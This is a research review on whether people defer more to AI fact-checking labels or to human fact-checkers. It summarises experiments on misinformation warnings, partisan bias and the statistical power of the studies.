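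These experts were weak competition for the AI, however, because Lu and colleagues invented their verdicts and made exactly half of them wrong. The regression compares headlines with correct experts to headlines with wrong ones, so this error rate doesn't automatically lower the expert's weight, but it may well have made the experts less credible. Participants in the AI groups saw the expert contradict the AI on half of the headlines that counted, so anyone who trusted the AI somewhat had reason to think the expert unreliable. A competent fact-checker would agree with an accurate AI far more often. In the second experiment, the verified experts had less influence when they agreed with the AI than when participants saw no AI, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the frequent disagreements had reduced trust in the experts generally.

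The experts had little influence even on participants who saw no AI verdict. The weights imply that these participants agreed with the self-described experts in the first experiment about 53% of the time, and with the verified experts in the second about 57%. Someone who ignored the experts would have agreed with them half the time. Each expert's verdict was a single word from a stranger, shown beside a small icon, without the evidence or named organisation that usually comes with a fact-check.

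Lu and colleagues found that the AI influenced people both directly and through other participants. Earlier participants in the AI's groups had seen its verdict before giving their own, so their verdicts passed on some of its influence.

The published weights understate the AI's lead in one respect. The expert's weight measures the difference between a correct expert and a wrong one, but the AI's measures the difference between a correct AI and no AI. The third experiment allows a fairer comparison. Changing the AI's verdict from wrong to correct had an effect of 1.62 (0.60 + 1.02), about five times the expert's 0.31. The AI clearly had more influence than these experts, but its lead would probably have been smaller over experts who were usually right and gave their reasons.

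### A chatbot with half its verdicts wrong

In *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), Lim and Simon Perrault had 527 Singapore residents judge 16 headlines from 2019 to 2021, mostly about COVID-19. Each headline appeared in a picture of a WhatsApp-style conversation with a fact-checking chatbot, which called it true or false and was wrong half the time. The chatbot credited its verdict to a government website, *The Straits Times* newspaper, an AI fact-checking system or no source, and every participant saw all four versions.

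Participants agreed with 68% of the verdicts credited to AI, 61% of those credited to the newspaper, 61% of those with no source and 58% of those credited to the government. The verdicts were no more accurate than chance, so someone who ignored them would have agreed with about 50%. Agreement exceeded that baseline by 18 points for AI, 11 for the newspaper and 8 for the government. AI's lead over each of the other three conditions was statistically significant, but the source explained less than 1% of the variation in whether people agreed.

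Stated trust ran in the opposite direction, with participants giving the government 5.45 on a seven-point scale, news outlets 5.01 and AI 4.51. Lim suggests that people may trust the government and the press to provide news but not to judge it. Many of the headlines concerned the government's own conduct, and some Singaporeans see the newspapers as the government's mouthpiece. Susmann and Wegener's fire investigator similarly lost credibility when he owned stock in the warehouse company.

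Suspicion of the government can't be the whole explanation. Crediting a verdict to AI raised agreement seven points above the level for verdicts with no source, while crediting one to the newspaper made no difference. But Lim didn't include independent fact-checkers, who would have had less of a stake in the answers than the government did.

The extra deference to AI helped participants only when the AI was right. On a four-point scale of accuracy, they averaged 3.02 after a correct AI verdict, higher than after correct verdicts from any other source. After a wrong AI verdict they averaged 2.33, lower than after wrong verdicts from the newspaper or the government. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was about the same whichever source the chatbot named.

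### How far the deference goes

Software can have more influence than other advisers even if people rely mainly on their own judgment. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, reanalysed an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of 11 judgments each. In each sequence, participants judged the same news item one after another and could see the earlier judgments. In two thirds of the sequences, they also saw an AI verdict.

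When participants recorded a first impression before seeing the AI's verdict, they gave that verdict about half as much weight as their own impression, on average, but as much as the judgments of three or four earlier participants. When they saw the AI's verdict first, they gave it as much weight as the judgments of about six earlier participants. A minority gave the AI more weight than their own impression.

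Given how accurate the AI was, most participants deferred to it very little. It was right 75% of the time, while people judging alone were right about 51.5% of the time. The evidence in a verdict can be measured by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which makes the AI's verdict worth

$$\frac{\ln(0.75/0.25)}{\ln(0.515/0.485)} \approx 18$$

independent human impressions. A participant who knew both accuracy rates would have followed the AI every time. Participants didn't know them, and may have thought that their own impressions were much better than chance.

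The human advisers in this experiment were ordinary participants, so its results apply more to crowd labels than to professional fact-checkers. Of these studies, only Horne's compared AI with advisers labelled as fact-checkers, and it didn't establish that AI had more influence on average. It is stronger evidence against a fact-checker advantage. Even at the end of the confidence interval most favourable to fact-checkers, their warning lowered trust by only 0.015 more than AI's did, about an eighth of the fact-checker warning's total effect. For correct warnings on false posts, fact-checkers probably had no meaningful advantage, at least among people like Horne's participants.

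All of these experiments were about whether a claim was true, not whether AI had made something. Software could have a larger advantage in AI detection if people see it as a more technical question, but these results can't confirm that. Participants in the Singapore study and the health-headline experiments also didn't learn which AI verdicts were wrong while they were still answering, so these studies can't show whether people keep following software after seeing it make a mistake.

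## The case that people defer more to human fact-checkers

A fact-checker who rejects the Tyson picture can publish the evidence under an organisation's name, and an organisation that gets it wrong has to publish a correction or risk losing readers. A detector usually gives no reasons a layperson could check, and it is often unclear who is responsible for its mistakes. People who see only a short label may therefore assume that a fact-checker's verdict is backed by more evidence and accountability than a detector's.

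A reader who suspects fact-checkers of going easy on one party can still believe that they looked for evidence before calling a picture fake, so this argument doesn't require people to think fact-checkers are neutral. But if people defer to fact-checkers because they value evidence, software that shows its reasons should be able to win as much deference.

### Experiments from before ChatGPT

Seo, Xiong and Lee (2019), in *Trust It or Not*, tested a similar question in two experiments with US workers on Mechanical Turk. In July 2018, 552 people judged eight political headlines laid out as Facebook posts, half of them fake. One group saw no warnings. In the other groups, each fake headline carried one of three warnings: "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact.com", "Disputed by a Machine Learning Algorithm", or the machine-learning warning with a claim of 97% accuracy.

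In October 2018, Seo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 624 new participants and removed the publishers' names from the headlines. They also replaced the 97% claim with a bar chart of the algorithm's supposed ratings of the source, the text and the picture. No algorithm had judged the headlines in either experiment. Participants could say they were unsure, which counted as a wrong answer.

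| Experiment | Warning on fake headlines | Fake headlines judged inaccurate | Real headlines judged accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | None | 72.6% | 39.7% |
| July | Fact-checkers | 79.2% | 45.1% |
| July | Machine learning | 71.7% | 38.4% |
| July | Machine learning, "97% accuracy" | 74.5% | 39.7% |
| October | None | 70.1% | 44.8% |
| October | Fact-checkers | 73.9% | 42.5% |
| October | Machine learning | 73.8% | 39.8% |
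| October | Machine learning with chart | 78.3% | 43.0% |

In July, only the fact-checkers' warning did reliably better than no warning. It raised correct answers across all headlines from 56% to 62%, while "unsure" answers fell by about as much, from 29% to 22%. The warning seems mainly to have helped people who would otherwise not have committed themselves. Seo and colleagues also calculated a measure of how well people tell fake headlines from real ones, which allows for a general readiness to call headlines fake:

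$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here H is the share of fake headlines that a person calls inaccurate, F is the share of real headlines that the person calls inaccurate, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A score of zero means that the person can't tell fake headlines from real ones. The average score was 1.17 with no warning, 1.37 with the fact-checkers' warning and almost as high, at 1.34, with the warning from software said to be 97% accurate. Neither improvement was statistically significant.

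In October, the fact-checkers' advantage disappeared. People rejected almost the same share of fake headlines whether fact-checkers or a plain algorithm disputed them, even though removing the publisher should have made people rely more on the warning. Most participants in the first experiment had said they judged headlines mainly by the publisher. The group that saw the chart did best, with a d′ of 1.41 against 1.20 for no warning. This fits the idea that people respond to reasons, even when software supplies them, although the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048).

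Participants, however, said they trusted the fact-checkers' warning more. In July, 40% of those who saw it said they trusted it a lot or a great deal, compared with 25% for the plain machine-learning warning. In October, the figures were 31% for the fact-checkers' warning, 7.5% for the plain machine-learning warning and 12% for the machine-learning warning with the chart. Showing reasons apparently improved people's judgments without making the software seem much more trustworthy.

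In a study published in April 2020, Yaqub and colleagues asked about sharing and found a larger advantage for fact-checkers. According to NYU Tandon's *Researchers find that red-flagging misinformation could slow the spread of fake news* (2020), more than 1,500 US residents each saw 12 headlines and said whether they would share the articles with friends. The headlines came from a set of 72, split equally among true, false and satirical stories (Bikoff, Indiana University, 2020). Only the false and satirical headlines carried a warning, in red. One version read "Multiple fact-checking journalists dispute the credibility of this news", and the others attributed the same judgment to major news outlets, a majority of Americans, or "computer algorithms using AI".

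The table shows how far each warning reduced the number of false and satirical headlines that people intended to share, compared with no warning:

| Source named in the warning | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 43% | 61% | 40% | 19% |
| News media | 25% | 36% | 29% | 4.5% |
| The public | 22% | 37% | 17% | 6.7% |
| AI | 22% | 40% | 16% | 8.1% increase |

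In Yaqub and colleagues' study, fact-checkers came first in all three political groups, whereas Horne later found AI slightly ahead in reducing trust in false posts. AI did poorly in the Yaqub study largely because of the results among Republicans. Among Democrats, it did slightly better than the news media and the public. The increase among Republicans may be partly chance, because if participants were spread evenly over the five conditions and three political groups, each party figure is based on only about 100 people.

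The result may also reflect people's reasons for sharing. Participants' most common reason for sharing fake stories was that they were funny, and half of the headlines with warnings were satire. People might hold back a story that journalists have publicly disputed because they fear looking foolish in front of friends, but worry less about this if an unnamed algorithm has disputed it. Fact-checker warnings would then reduce sharing more, even if both warnings had the same effect on belief.

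Both experiments compared fairly authoritative human sources with unnamed software. Seo and colleagues named two well-known fact-checking organisations but did not name the machine-learning algorithm. Yaqub and colleagues mentioned multiple journalists in their warning, which suggests that several people had reached the same verdict independently. A fairer comparison would pair a known fact-checking organisation with a known detection product, or leave both unnamed.

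The experiments also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Seo and colleagues suspected that their participants might not understand what machine learning was, and people who have since used chatbots may respond differently. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) reports that AI-generated credibility scores influenced how 1,000 people perceived political news more than likes and shares did. The 22% figure for AI may therefore no longer hold.

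### What people say about fact-checkers' labels

Respondents to Jia and Lee's national survey, *Journalistic interventions matter*, gave fact-checkers' labels the highest ratings. The survey ran in March 2022, so it also predates ChatGPT. Ratings of algorithms' labels did not differ significantly from ratings of labels by users or news media. Respondents therefore seem to have valued professional fact-checking in particular, rather than human labels in general.

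People who distrusted the news media tended to give lower ratings to both fact-checkers' and algorithms' labels. Each additional point of trust in the news media went with a rating about 0.24 points higher for fact-checkers' labels and 0.25 points higher for algorithms' labels. These ratings don't support the idea that people who distrust journalists see algorithms as a neutral alternative. Republicans also rated all four kinds of label lower than Democrats did.

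But these ratings are only opinions about labels. Some respondents may have been thinking of a label's effect on other people, and others may have been saying who ought to check facts. Such opinions can also differ greatly from behaviour. In Seo and colleagues' October experiment, participants trusted the fact-checkers' warning about four times as often as the plain algorithm's, but rejected no more fake headlines because of it.

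"Fact-checker" can also mean very different organisations. In *I don't trust them* (Habib, Elsharawy and Rahman, 2024), 655 US participants each rated two headlines in August 2023, one about COVID-19 vaccines and one that portrayed Muslims negatively. Every headline, true or false, carried a notice that independent fact-checkers had found inaccuracies in it. The study varied the body named in the notice across eight categories: government agencies, religious organisations, universities, charities and other NGOs, news outlets, fact-checking organisations, international bodies and companies.

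Habib and colleagues found that trust in the organisations they studied varied widely and largely followed politics, with conservatives more negative than liberals. Participants often saw major news outlets as biased. For Poynter.org, the specialised fact-checking organisation in the study, trust did not differ by politics or topic. If that is right, specialised fact-checkers may escape some of the suspicion people feel towards the press.

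It is weak evidence, though. Each person gave only two ratings, spread over eight categories, so Poynter received about 160 ratings, or around 55 for each of the three political groups. The study could easily have missed a moderate difference. None of the eight categories was software. Labels seemed to discourage people from sharing the headlines despite the disagreements over trust, but Habib and colleagues couldn't measure by how much because every headline had a label.

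### A chatbot's fact-checks against a person's

If people value evidence, they should learn more from a well-supported human fact-check than from a chatbot's opinion. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) found such a difference among 2,159 US participants in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They tested ChatGPT 3.5, a chatbot built on a large language model.

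Participants saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some saw the headlines alone, some saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, some could click to reveal it, and some saw a fact-check written by a person. In each condition, one group said whether they believed each headline and another said whether they would share it. DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment in belief as the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones.

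ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines (90%) and was unsure about the other two. Yet people who had to see its answers scored 4.5 percentage points lower on discernment than people who saw no fact-checks (95% confidence interval −10.0 to 0.9). The human-written checks raised discernment by 18 points (12 to 24) and the equivalent score for sharing by 9 points. ChatGPT's answers left the sharing score almost unchanged.

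The 90% figure hides how badly ChatGPT did on true headlines. It confirmed only three of the 20, called four of them false and was unsure about 13. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points. These cases made up a fifth of the true headlines and a tenth of the false ones, so their combined effect on discernment was about

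$$-12.8 \times \frac{4}{20} - 9.1 \times \frac{2}{20} \approx -3.5$$

percentage points, which is most of the overall drop.

The harm from "unsure" answers may come from their wording. ChatGPT often wrote that the event was possible but that it had no information on whether it had happened, and people may have taken this as mild support for the headline. Such answers also made participants about 10 points more willing to share the false headlines. But when ChatGPT correctly confirmed a true headline, participants became 11 points more willing to share it.

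People followed ChatGPT to some extent, including when it was wrong, so simply ignoring software doesn't explain why it failed to improve their discernment. But its influence was limited. Among participants who could choose whether to see its answers, those who opened its correct verdict on a false headline were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't. Because people chose which answers to open, the verdict itself may not have increased belief. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that people may already have made up their minds and wanted confirmation, but if so, many kept their opinion after reading that the headline was false.

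The difference between the human and ChatGPT conditions probably reflects the quality of the fact-checks more than who wrote them. The human-written checks were always right. They opened with a plain statement that the claim was true or false, followed by an assessment of whether the publisher was trustworthy and a few supporting details. About 15.6 points of their 18-point effect came from increased belief in true headlines, on which ChatGPT rarely gave a useful answer. They lowered belief in false headlines, which ChatGPT nearly always identified as false, by only about 2.4 points.

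The human fact-checks, which DeVerna wrote himself, also weren't labeled as human-written. The people who read them knew only that they would receive fact-checking information, while those in the ChatGPT conditions knew that theirs came from ChatGPT. The experiment therefore can't show that naming a human source makes a fact-check more persuasive, and DeVerna and colleagues call for separate research on disclosing the source.

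The timing of the data collection also makes the size of the human advantage uncertain. DeVerna and colleagues collected the data for the control and ChatGPT conditions in March 2023, but added the human-written checks between March and June 2024 after reviewers asked for them. Participants in 2024 had another year to hear about the true stories, which could have raised their belief without any fact-check. This may not explain a gain of nearly 16 points, but random assignment can't rule it out because the groups took part a year apart.

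### People who follow fact-checkers they distrust

Stated trust can also underestimate how far people defer. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined the 21 experiments on fact-checkers' labels mentioned with Horne's results, with 14,133 US participants in total. Ten measured belief and 11 measured sharing, and Martel and Rand ran them in 2021 and 2022, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). Some participants saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false headlines, and others saw none.

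The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% on average and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Even among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. In an earlier analysis of 21 experiments for his 2023 thesis, *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, Martel found that distrust weakened the warnings' effect on belief but found no evidence that it weakened their effect on sharing.

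Trust in fact-checkers therefore predicts deference, but not very strongly. If the most distrustful group was two standard deviations below the average in trust, each standard deviation would correspond to a difference of about seven percentage points in how much a warning reduced belief. The gap between fact-checkers and algorithms in Jia and Lee's survey, a sixth of a standard deviation, would correspond to only about one point. This estimate is rough at best, because it uses differences between people who saw the same source to predict a difference between sources. But it suggests that the survey's ranking could be correct even if the source of a warning makes almost no difference to what people believe.

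Martel and Rand offer several explanations for why people who distrust fact-checkers respond to them at all. One is that people may trust fact-checkers' skill but distrust their choice of what to check. This fits the argument for fact-checkers well, since a viewer who thinks they ignore one party's lies could still accept their verdict on the Tyson picture. Some Republicans may also have overstated their distrust in the survey to signal party loyalty. In either case, a platform that replaced fact-checkers with software because many users say they distrust them might lose a source that those users partly follow.

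Martel and Rand also suggest that a warning may work with less deference, by prompting people to look at a headline again and notice for themselves that it seems false, even if they give the fact-checkers' opinion no weight. A warning from software could do the same, but their experiments didn't include one, so they can't show whether users who distrust fact-checkers would respond to it more or less than to the fact-checkers' warning.

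## The case that the source makes little difference on average

If a warning works by making people look at a post again, as Martel and Rand suggest, it may hardly matter who issued it. The source could also matter to individual viewers but make no difference on average, because many people hold both favourable and unfavourable beliefs about machines. Someone who thinks software is impartial but can't grasp context has one reason to prefer the detector and another to prefer the fact-checker.

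This would help explain why earlier experiments had different results. AI was slightly ahead in Horne's study, fact-checkers were ahead in Seo and colleagues' July experiment, and the two were level in October. If the opposing beliefs are about equally strong, small changes in the wording, the task or the sample could change which one is ahead.

### An experiment on who checks and how

*When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with 291 US adults. Participants saw six news headlines of varying credibility, laid out as social media posts in an app called FactDeck. Some read that an AI system had checked the posts, and others read that human fact-checkers had.

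Liao and colleagues also varied the explanation for the verdict, which made six groups of about 48 people each. The evidence-based explanation referred to information that contradicted the post. The feature-based one pointed to suspicious wording or unusual phrasing. The "black box" version gave no reason.

Participants trusted the AI about as much as the human fact-checkers, according to *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, Penn State's account of the study. But their trust was higher when the interface brought to mind machines' objectivity and precision (the positive machine heuristic), and lower when it brought to mind machines' lack of human judgment (the negative machine heuristic). Liao attributes the similar levels of trust to these beliefs offsetting each other.

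Evidence-based checking was more likely to bring to mind the negative belief about machines' limits, perhaps because weighing evidence seems like a job for a person. Participants still understood it better than feature-based checking, and they preferred some explanation to none.

Liao and colleagues measured trust in the checker, which can be a misleading guide to deference. In the Singapore experiment, participants trusted AI least but agreed with it most. Liao and colleagues also assigned labels and explanations at random, but not participants' beliefs about the checker, so some participants may have called it precise because they already trusted it, rather than trusting it because they thought it was precise.

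### How the beliefs can cancel out

Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agency in Fact-Checking*, gave each of 506 Beijing residents one of two conspiracy articles, about a Chinese airliner crash or about Pfizer supposedly mutating the COVID-19 virus for profit. Each article named either an AI or a human journalist as its author and carried a warning from either an AI or a human fact-checker.

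Lan and colleagues measured the two beliefs with questions adapted from the research group of S. Shyam Sundar, who proposed the machine heuristic and worked on Liao's study. Participants rated the fact-checker from 1 to 5 on four favourable statements, such as "is error free" and "has machine-like precision". Four more items measured the negative belief. Two described the checker as mechanistic and as lacking human intuition. The other two credited it with detecting emotion and understanding context, so Lan and colleagues scored them in reverse.

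Crediting the warning to AI strengthened both beliefs. The positive score averaged 3.49 for the AI checker and 2.98 for the human one, and the negative score averaged 3.30 for the AI checker and 2.30 for the human one. Part of the gap in the negative score probably comes from the questions, since few people would say that a human checker lacks human intuition.

Multiplying a label's effect on a belief by that belief's association with an outcome gives an estimate of how much influence passes through the belief. For AI authors compared with human authors, the estimated effects on how credible people found the article, on a seven-point scale, were

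$$(0.54 \times 0.33) + (1.03 \times -0.20) \approx 0.18 - 0.21 = -0.03$$

Each of the two effects was statistically significant, but together they came to almost nothing. This is the kind of cancellation that Liao proposes.

This did not happen with the fact-checkers, though. The AI checker strengthened both beliefs about as much as the AI author did, but neither belief led to a significant change in the article's credibility. The source of the warning made no detectable difference to credibility because beliefs about the checker hardly mattered. People were only slightly more willing to correct others who shared such news when the checker was AI, averaging 3.09 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.06 when it was human.

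Describing a platform's detector in terms that suggest precision could increase deference to it if people's beliefs cancel out, but would have no effect if those beliefs are irrelevant.

Any balance between the beliefs may also be temporary. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a later study by Liao and Sundar in which more conversational chatbots weakened the negative belief, even when their information was "ridiculously wrong". So someone who asks a chatbot whether the Tyson picture is real may defer to software more than someone who only sees a detector's score.

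### Whether detectors do what people think machines do well

A detector is a feature-based checker because it examines the picture itself rather than outside evidence about Tyson's fight. In Penn State's account of the research, Sundar says people consider AI good at picking up "low-level linguistic features" and humans better at corroborating evidence from several sources. Participants also tended to trust AI more for spotting red flags, according to the same account. If this holds for AI detection, people should doubt a detector less than they doubt software said to weigh evidence.

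The inference is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Liao and colleagues report in their abstract that evidence-based checking triggered the negative belief more often, not that people trusted software more than humans when both flagged suspicious features. Feature-based checking was also harder to understand, which could reduce the trust a detector gains by avoiding doubts about its judgment.

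The study was about false news, where odd phrasing is only indirect evidence because a badly worded post can still be true. An AI-content detector judges whether AI made the item, and unusual features bear directly on that, so people might find them more convincing.

Liao's participants, however, could see the suspicious wording for themselves. People scrolling through a feed can't check a faint pattern in a picture's pixel noise, and most detector labels don't mention one. For viewers, such a label is closer to the black-box version than to the feature-based one.

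Source and method also go together in real feeds, but Liao and colleagues deliberately separated them. Even if people gave the names "AI" and "fact-checkers" equal weight, they might defer more to a fact-checker who links to footage of the fight. A label that says only "AI-generated, according to fact-checkers" would not have that advantage.

An earlier experiment by Maria Molina and Sundar came closer to detection, because the system classified posts instead of checking claims. In *When AI moderates online content* (2022), 676 people learned that AI, a human moderator or both had decided whether to flag a post for hate speech or suicidal content. They trusted AI as much as humans overall, but again their trust depended on which belief about machines came to mind.

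According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, participants who could add their own terms to the list of words an AI moderator used to classify posts trusted it as much as a human editor. A comparable detector might let people mark the part of a picture they find suspicious and see how the score changes. But recognising hate speech requires understanding context and intention, so people may have doubted the AI moderator's judgment more than they would doubt a detector's.

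### Effects on belief and on perceived quality

The evidence most favourable to this view comes from a much larger study. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three experiments with 3,978 people in total. Participants read fact-checks presented as either human-generated or AI-assisted. Some of the AI-assisted checks were described as written entirely by AI, and others as written by people and retrieved by AI.

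The fact-checks helped people tell true claims from false ones even when they knew that AI was involved. This held even among participants who had no favourable attitude towards AI beforehand. In some cases, knowing about the AI also made Republicans see less political bias in the fact-check.

Chae and Tewksbury measured something closer to deference than Liao and colleagues did, but their participants read fact-checks rather than two-word labels. Readers who can assess an explanation have less need to rely on the source's name. Chae and Tewksbury's finding that the effect persisted also doesn't mean that the AI-assisted and human checks worked equally well.

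Lan and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Bissell in which human and AI interventions did not differ in their effects on belief in misinformation about COVID-19 vaccination. In *More Than Just Warnings* (2025), an experiment with 537 people, the source of a credibility rating had little effect on people's opinions, except on how informative they found the rating.

Crediting a fact-check to AI rather than humans also made it no more effective in a more political setting. Wang and Ophir (2026), in *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?*, showed 526 people a post in which a political influencer attacked a news outlet, along with a fact-check credited to AI or to humans. Whether participants shared the influencer's political identity did affect how accurate they found the post, how credible they found the fact-checker and how much they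 trusted the outlet.

This was true even of people who strongly believed in the objectivity of machines. The idea of offsetting beliefs does not easily explain this, because their positive belief should have outweighed any doubts and led them to favour AI. Perhaps political loyalty mattered so much that beliefs about machines had little influence. Explaining how the fact-checkers had worked did narrow the gap in how credible opposing partisans found them, so the process may have mattered more than the name.

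In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) assigned 480 people to read corrections by humans, by AI or by both working together. The corrections concerned health or social issues and relied on either facts or logic. People rated the AI's fact-checks lower in quality than the human ones and had more negative attitudes towards them, but rated the joint checks higher in quality.

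The AI and joint checks both triggered the machine heuristic more strongly than the human checks did, but they moved quality ratings in opposite directions, so beliefs about machines can't fully explain the ratings. Participants may have wanted software's precision as long as a person was also involved. If so, a label such as "Detected by AI, confirmed by fact-checkers" could do better than either source alone. However, the ratings measured perceived quality rather than belief, and people can accept a correction that they consider mediocre.

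Studies also define human fact-checkers differently. *When AI fact-checks false short-form health videos* (2025) gives social media platform administrators as an example of the human alternative to AI. Administrators work for the platform and may have no training in checking medical claims, so finding no difference between them and AI would not imply that there is none between professional fact-checkers and AI.

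### What difference could 291 people reveal?

A tie in a small study may simply be a missed difference. With two equal groups of *n* people, the smallest true difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level is roughly

$$d = 2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where *d* is in standard deviations. Liao and colleagues had about 145 people per source, so their experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.33. The table applies the same calculation to the other experiments, assuming that each divided its participants equally among the sources.

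| Study | People per source | Difference it could reliably detect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 145 | 0.33 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 160 | 0.31 |
| *When AI moderates online content* | 225 | 0.26 |
| Lan and colleagues | 253 | 0.25 |
| Wang and Ophir | 263 | 0.24 |

These figures are approximate, since repeated ratings and statistical controls can make a study more sensitive, but they are large for this subject. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, the entire effect of a label on belief in AI-made pictures was about 0.27 standard deviations. If trust in AI and trust in fact-checkers truly differed by that much, an experiment of Liao's size would fail to detect the difference more than a third of the time. It would fail to detect a gap as small as the one in Jia and Lee's survey about 70% of the time.

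The comparisons that matter most for detectors are even weaker, because they involve single groups of about 48 people. With only the feature-based explanation, the true difference between AI and humans would have to be about 0.57 standard deviations for the experiment to detect it reliably. For the experiment to detect a change in that difference between feature-based and evidence-based checking, the change would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations. So the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage for AI at feature-based tasks.

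Showing that two sources are practically equal takes a different kind of test, in which researchers choose the largest difference they would consider negligible and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If they chose 0.1 standard deviations and the true difference were zero, they would need about 1,700 people per label for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger difference. That is nearly twelve times as many as Liao and colleagues had. Van Erkel and colleagues' experiment in 16 countries was large enough to support such a conclusion, but it compared two human sources.

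Even a precise average of zero could hide opposite reactions. Suppose software labels work 0.2 standard deviations better than fact-checkers' labels for half of viewers and 0.2 worse for the other half. The average difference is zero, but the effect differs by 0.4 between the two groups. A study would need about 780 people to detect this reliably, even if the researchers knew how to divide the viewers. With 291 people, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.66 or more.

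Such divisions probably exist. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) starts from the observation that some users apply the positive belief about machines while others apply the negative one. Viewers who hold only one of these beliefs would clearly prefer one source, whereas the offsetting beliefs Liao describes could leave an individual viewer nearly indifferent.

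The effect of the source can also vary with the type of news and the reader's politics. *Balancing Artificial Intelligence and Human Expertise* (Kim and Lee, 2025) reports an experiment in Korea and the United States in which the better fact-checker depended on the type of news, with AI potentially more effective for straightforward stories. An experiment that mixes simple and complicated stories could therefore find no difference on average, even if the source matters for each type. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes two experiments with 370 people in which AI fact-checks outperformed human ones mainly among progressives, while conservatives responded about equally to both.

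## Whether politics and trust in institutions decide whom people believe

If software persuades people who reject human fact-checkers as biased, its advantage in the United States should be largest among conservatives. Jia, Boltz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Effects of Algorithmic vs. Community Label on Perceived Accuracy*, cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 70% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats said that fact-checkers favour one side. Horne's experiment fits this prediction, since the AI's warning was clearly more effective than the fact-checkers' among people who distrusted the news media. But in two other experiments, according to the University of Colorado Boulder, it was progressives who responded more to AI.

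Martel and Rand found that fact-checkers' labels work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. For those people to defer more to software, it would have to persuade them more than a fact-checker does.

### When a correction helps the other side

Partisans often judge a correction by which side it helps. Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang (2023) tested in *Digital Journalism* whether crediting the correction to AI weakens this habit. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, 645 people in the United States read a social media post with misinformation about either Democrats or Republicans, then read a fact-check from human experts, AI, a crowd, or human experts working with AI.

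Participants found a fact-check less credible when it cleared the opposing party of a false accusation. This bias persisted when the fact-check came from human experts, with or without AI, but was significantly smaller when it came from AI alone or from the crowd.

But the AI label didn't make fact-checks more credible overall. Average credibility was 3.89 for AI, 3.86 for human experts, 3.84 for the two together and 3.66 for the crowd. If about as many people read welcome corrections as unwelcome ones, AI's smaller gap and similar average mean that, compared with experts, it gained credibility with people who disliked the correction and lost about as much with people who liked it. For example, using invented figures, experts might score 4.2 for welcome corrections and 3.5 for unwelcome ones, while AI scores 4.0 and 3.8. The crowd's lower average suggests that it narrowed the gap mainly by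 making welcome corrections less credible.

Democrats can have this bias too, because they can resent a correction that helps Republicans just as much. So the experiment shows that software can seem fairer to people who dislike a verdict, whichever party they support. Whether they then stop believing the accusation is a separate question.

The same three researchers reported a similar reduction in bias for COVID-19 corrections in *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2023). Moon and Lee Ann Kahlor later compared fact-checks from AI with those from human scientists on climate change, nuclear energy and COVID-19. According to the University of Florida's *Don’t Believe Everything You Read Online*, participants again showed less partisan bias towards the AI fact-checks. They also put less trust in a story that benefited their own party after AI refuted it.

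Moon worked on all three studies, so their results are less independent than those of three separate teams. Wang and Ophir's results point the other way, since political identity mattered even for people who believed machines are objective.

### How liberals and conservatives respond to the same labels

Jia and colleagues measured whether people believed the false posts themselves. Starting in March 2021, they showed 1,677 US participants 12 posts about COVID-19, half of them false, on a website that imitated Twitter. They chose politically neutral posts and attributed them to invented candidates for Congress, who were all liberal for some participants and all conservative for others.

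The labels on the false posts said that "a misinformation detection algorithm", third-party fact-checkers or other users disputed the post's accuracy. A control group saw no labels. The table shows how far each label lowered the perceived accuracy of the false posts, on a seven-point scale:

| Participants | Candidates | Algorithm | Fact-checkers | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Conservative | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.18 (not significant) |
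| Conservative | Liberal | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Liberal | Conservative | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Liberal | Liberal | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Conservatives saw the algorithm's label as more objective and less politically biased than the fact-checkers' label, but it lowered their belief by only about 0.13 points more, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among liberals, the fact-checkers' label lowered belief more, by an even smaller margin. The algorithm's label lowered belief significantly more than only the label from other users, and only when conservatives read posts by conservative candidates.

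The pattern is in the direction that the argument for software predicts, and the study could have missed a modest effect. Only about 100 people saw each combination of label and candidate, and the standard errors imply a margin of at least 0.2 points on either side of the 0.13. The experiment may also have understated any difference, because participants who held the cursor over the algorithm's label learned that the platform had developed the algorithm with third-party fact-checkers. This gave conservatives who distrusted fact-checkers some reason to distrust the algorithm too.

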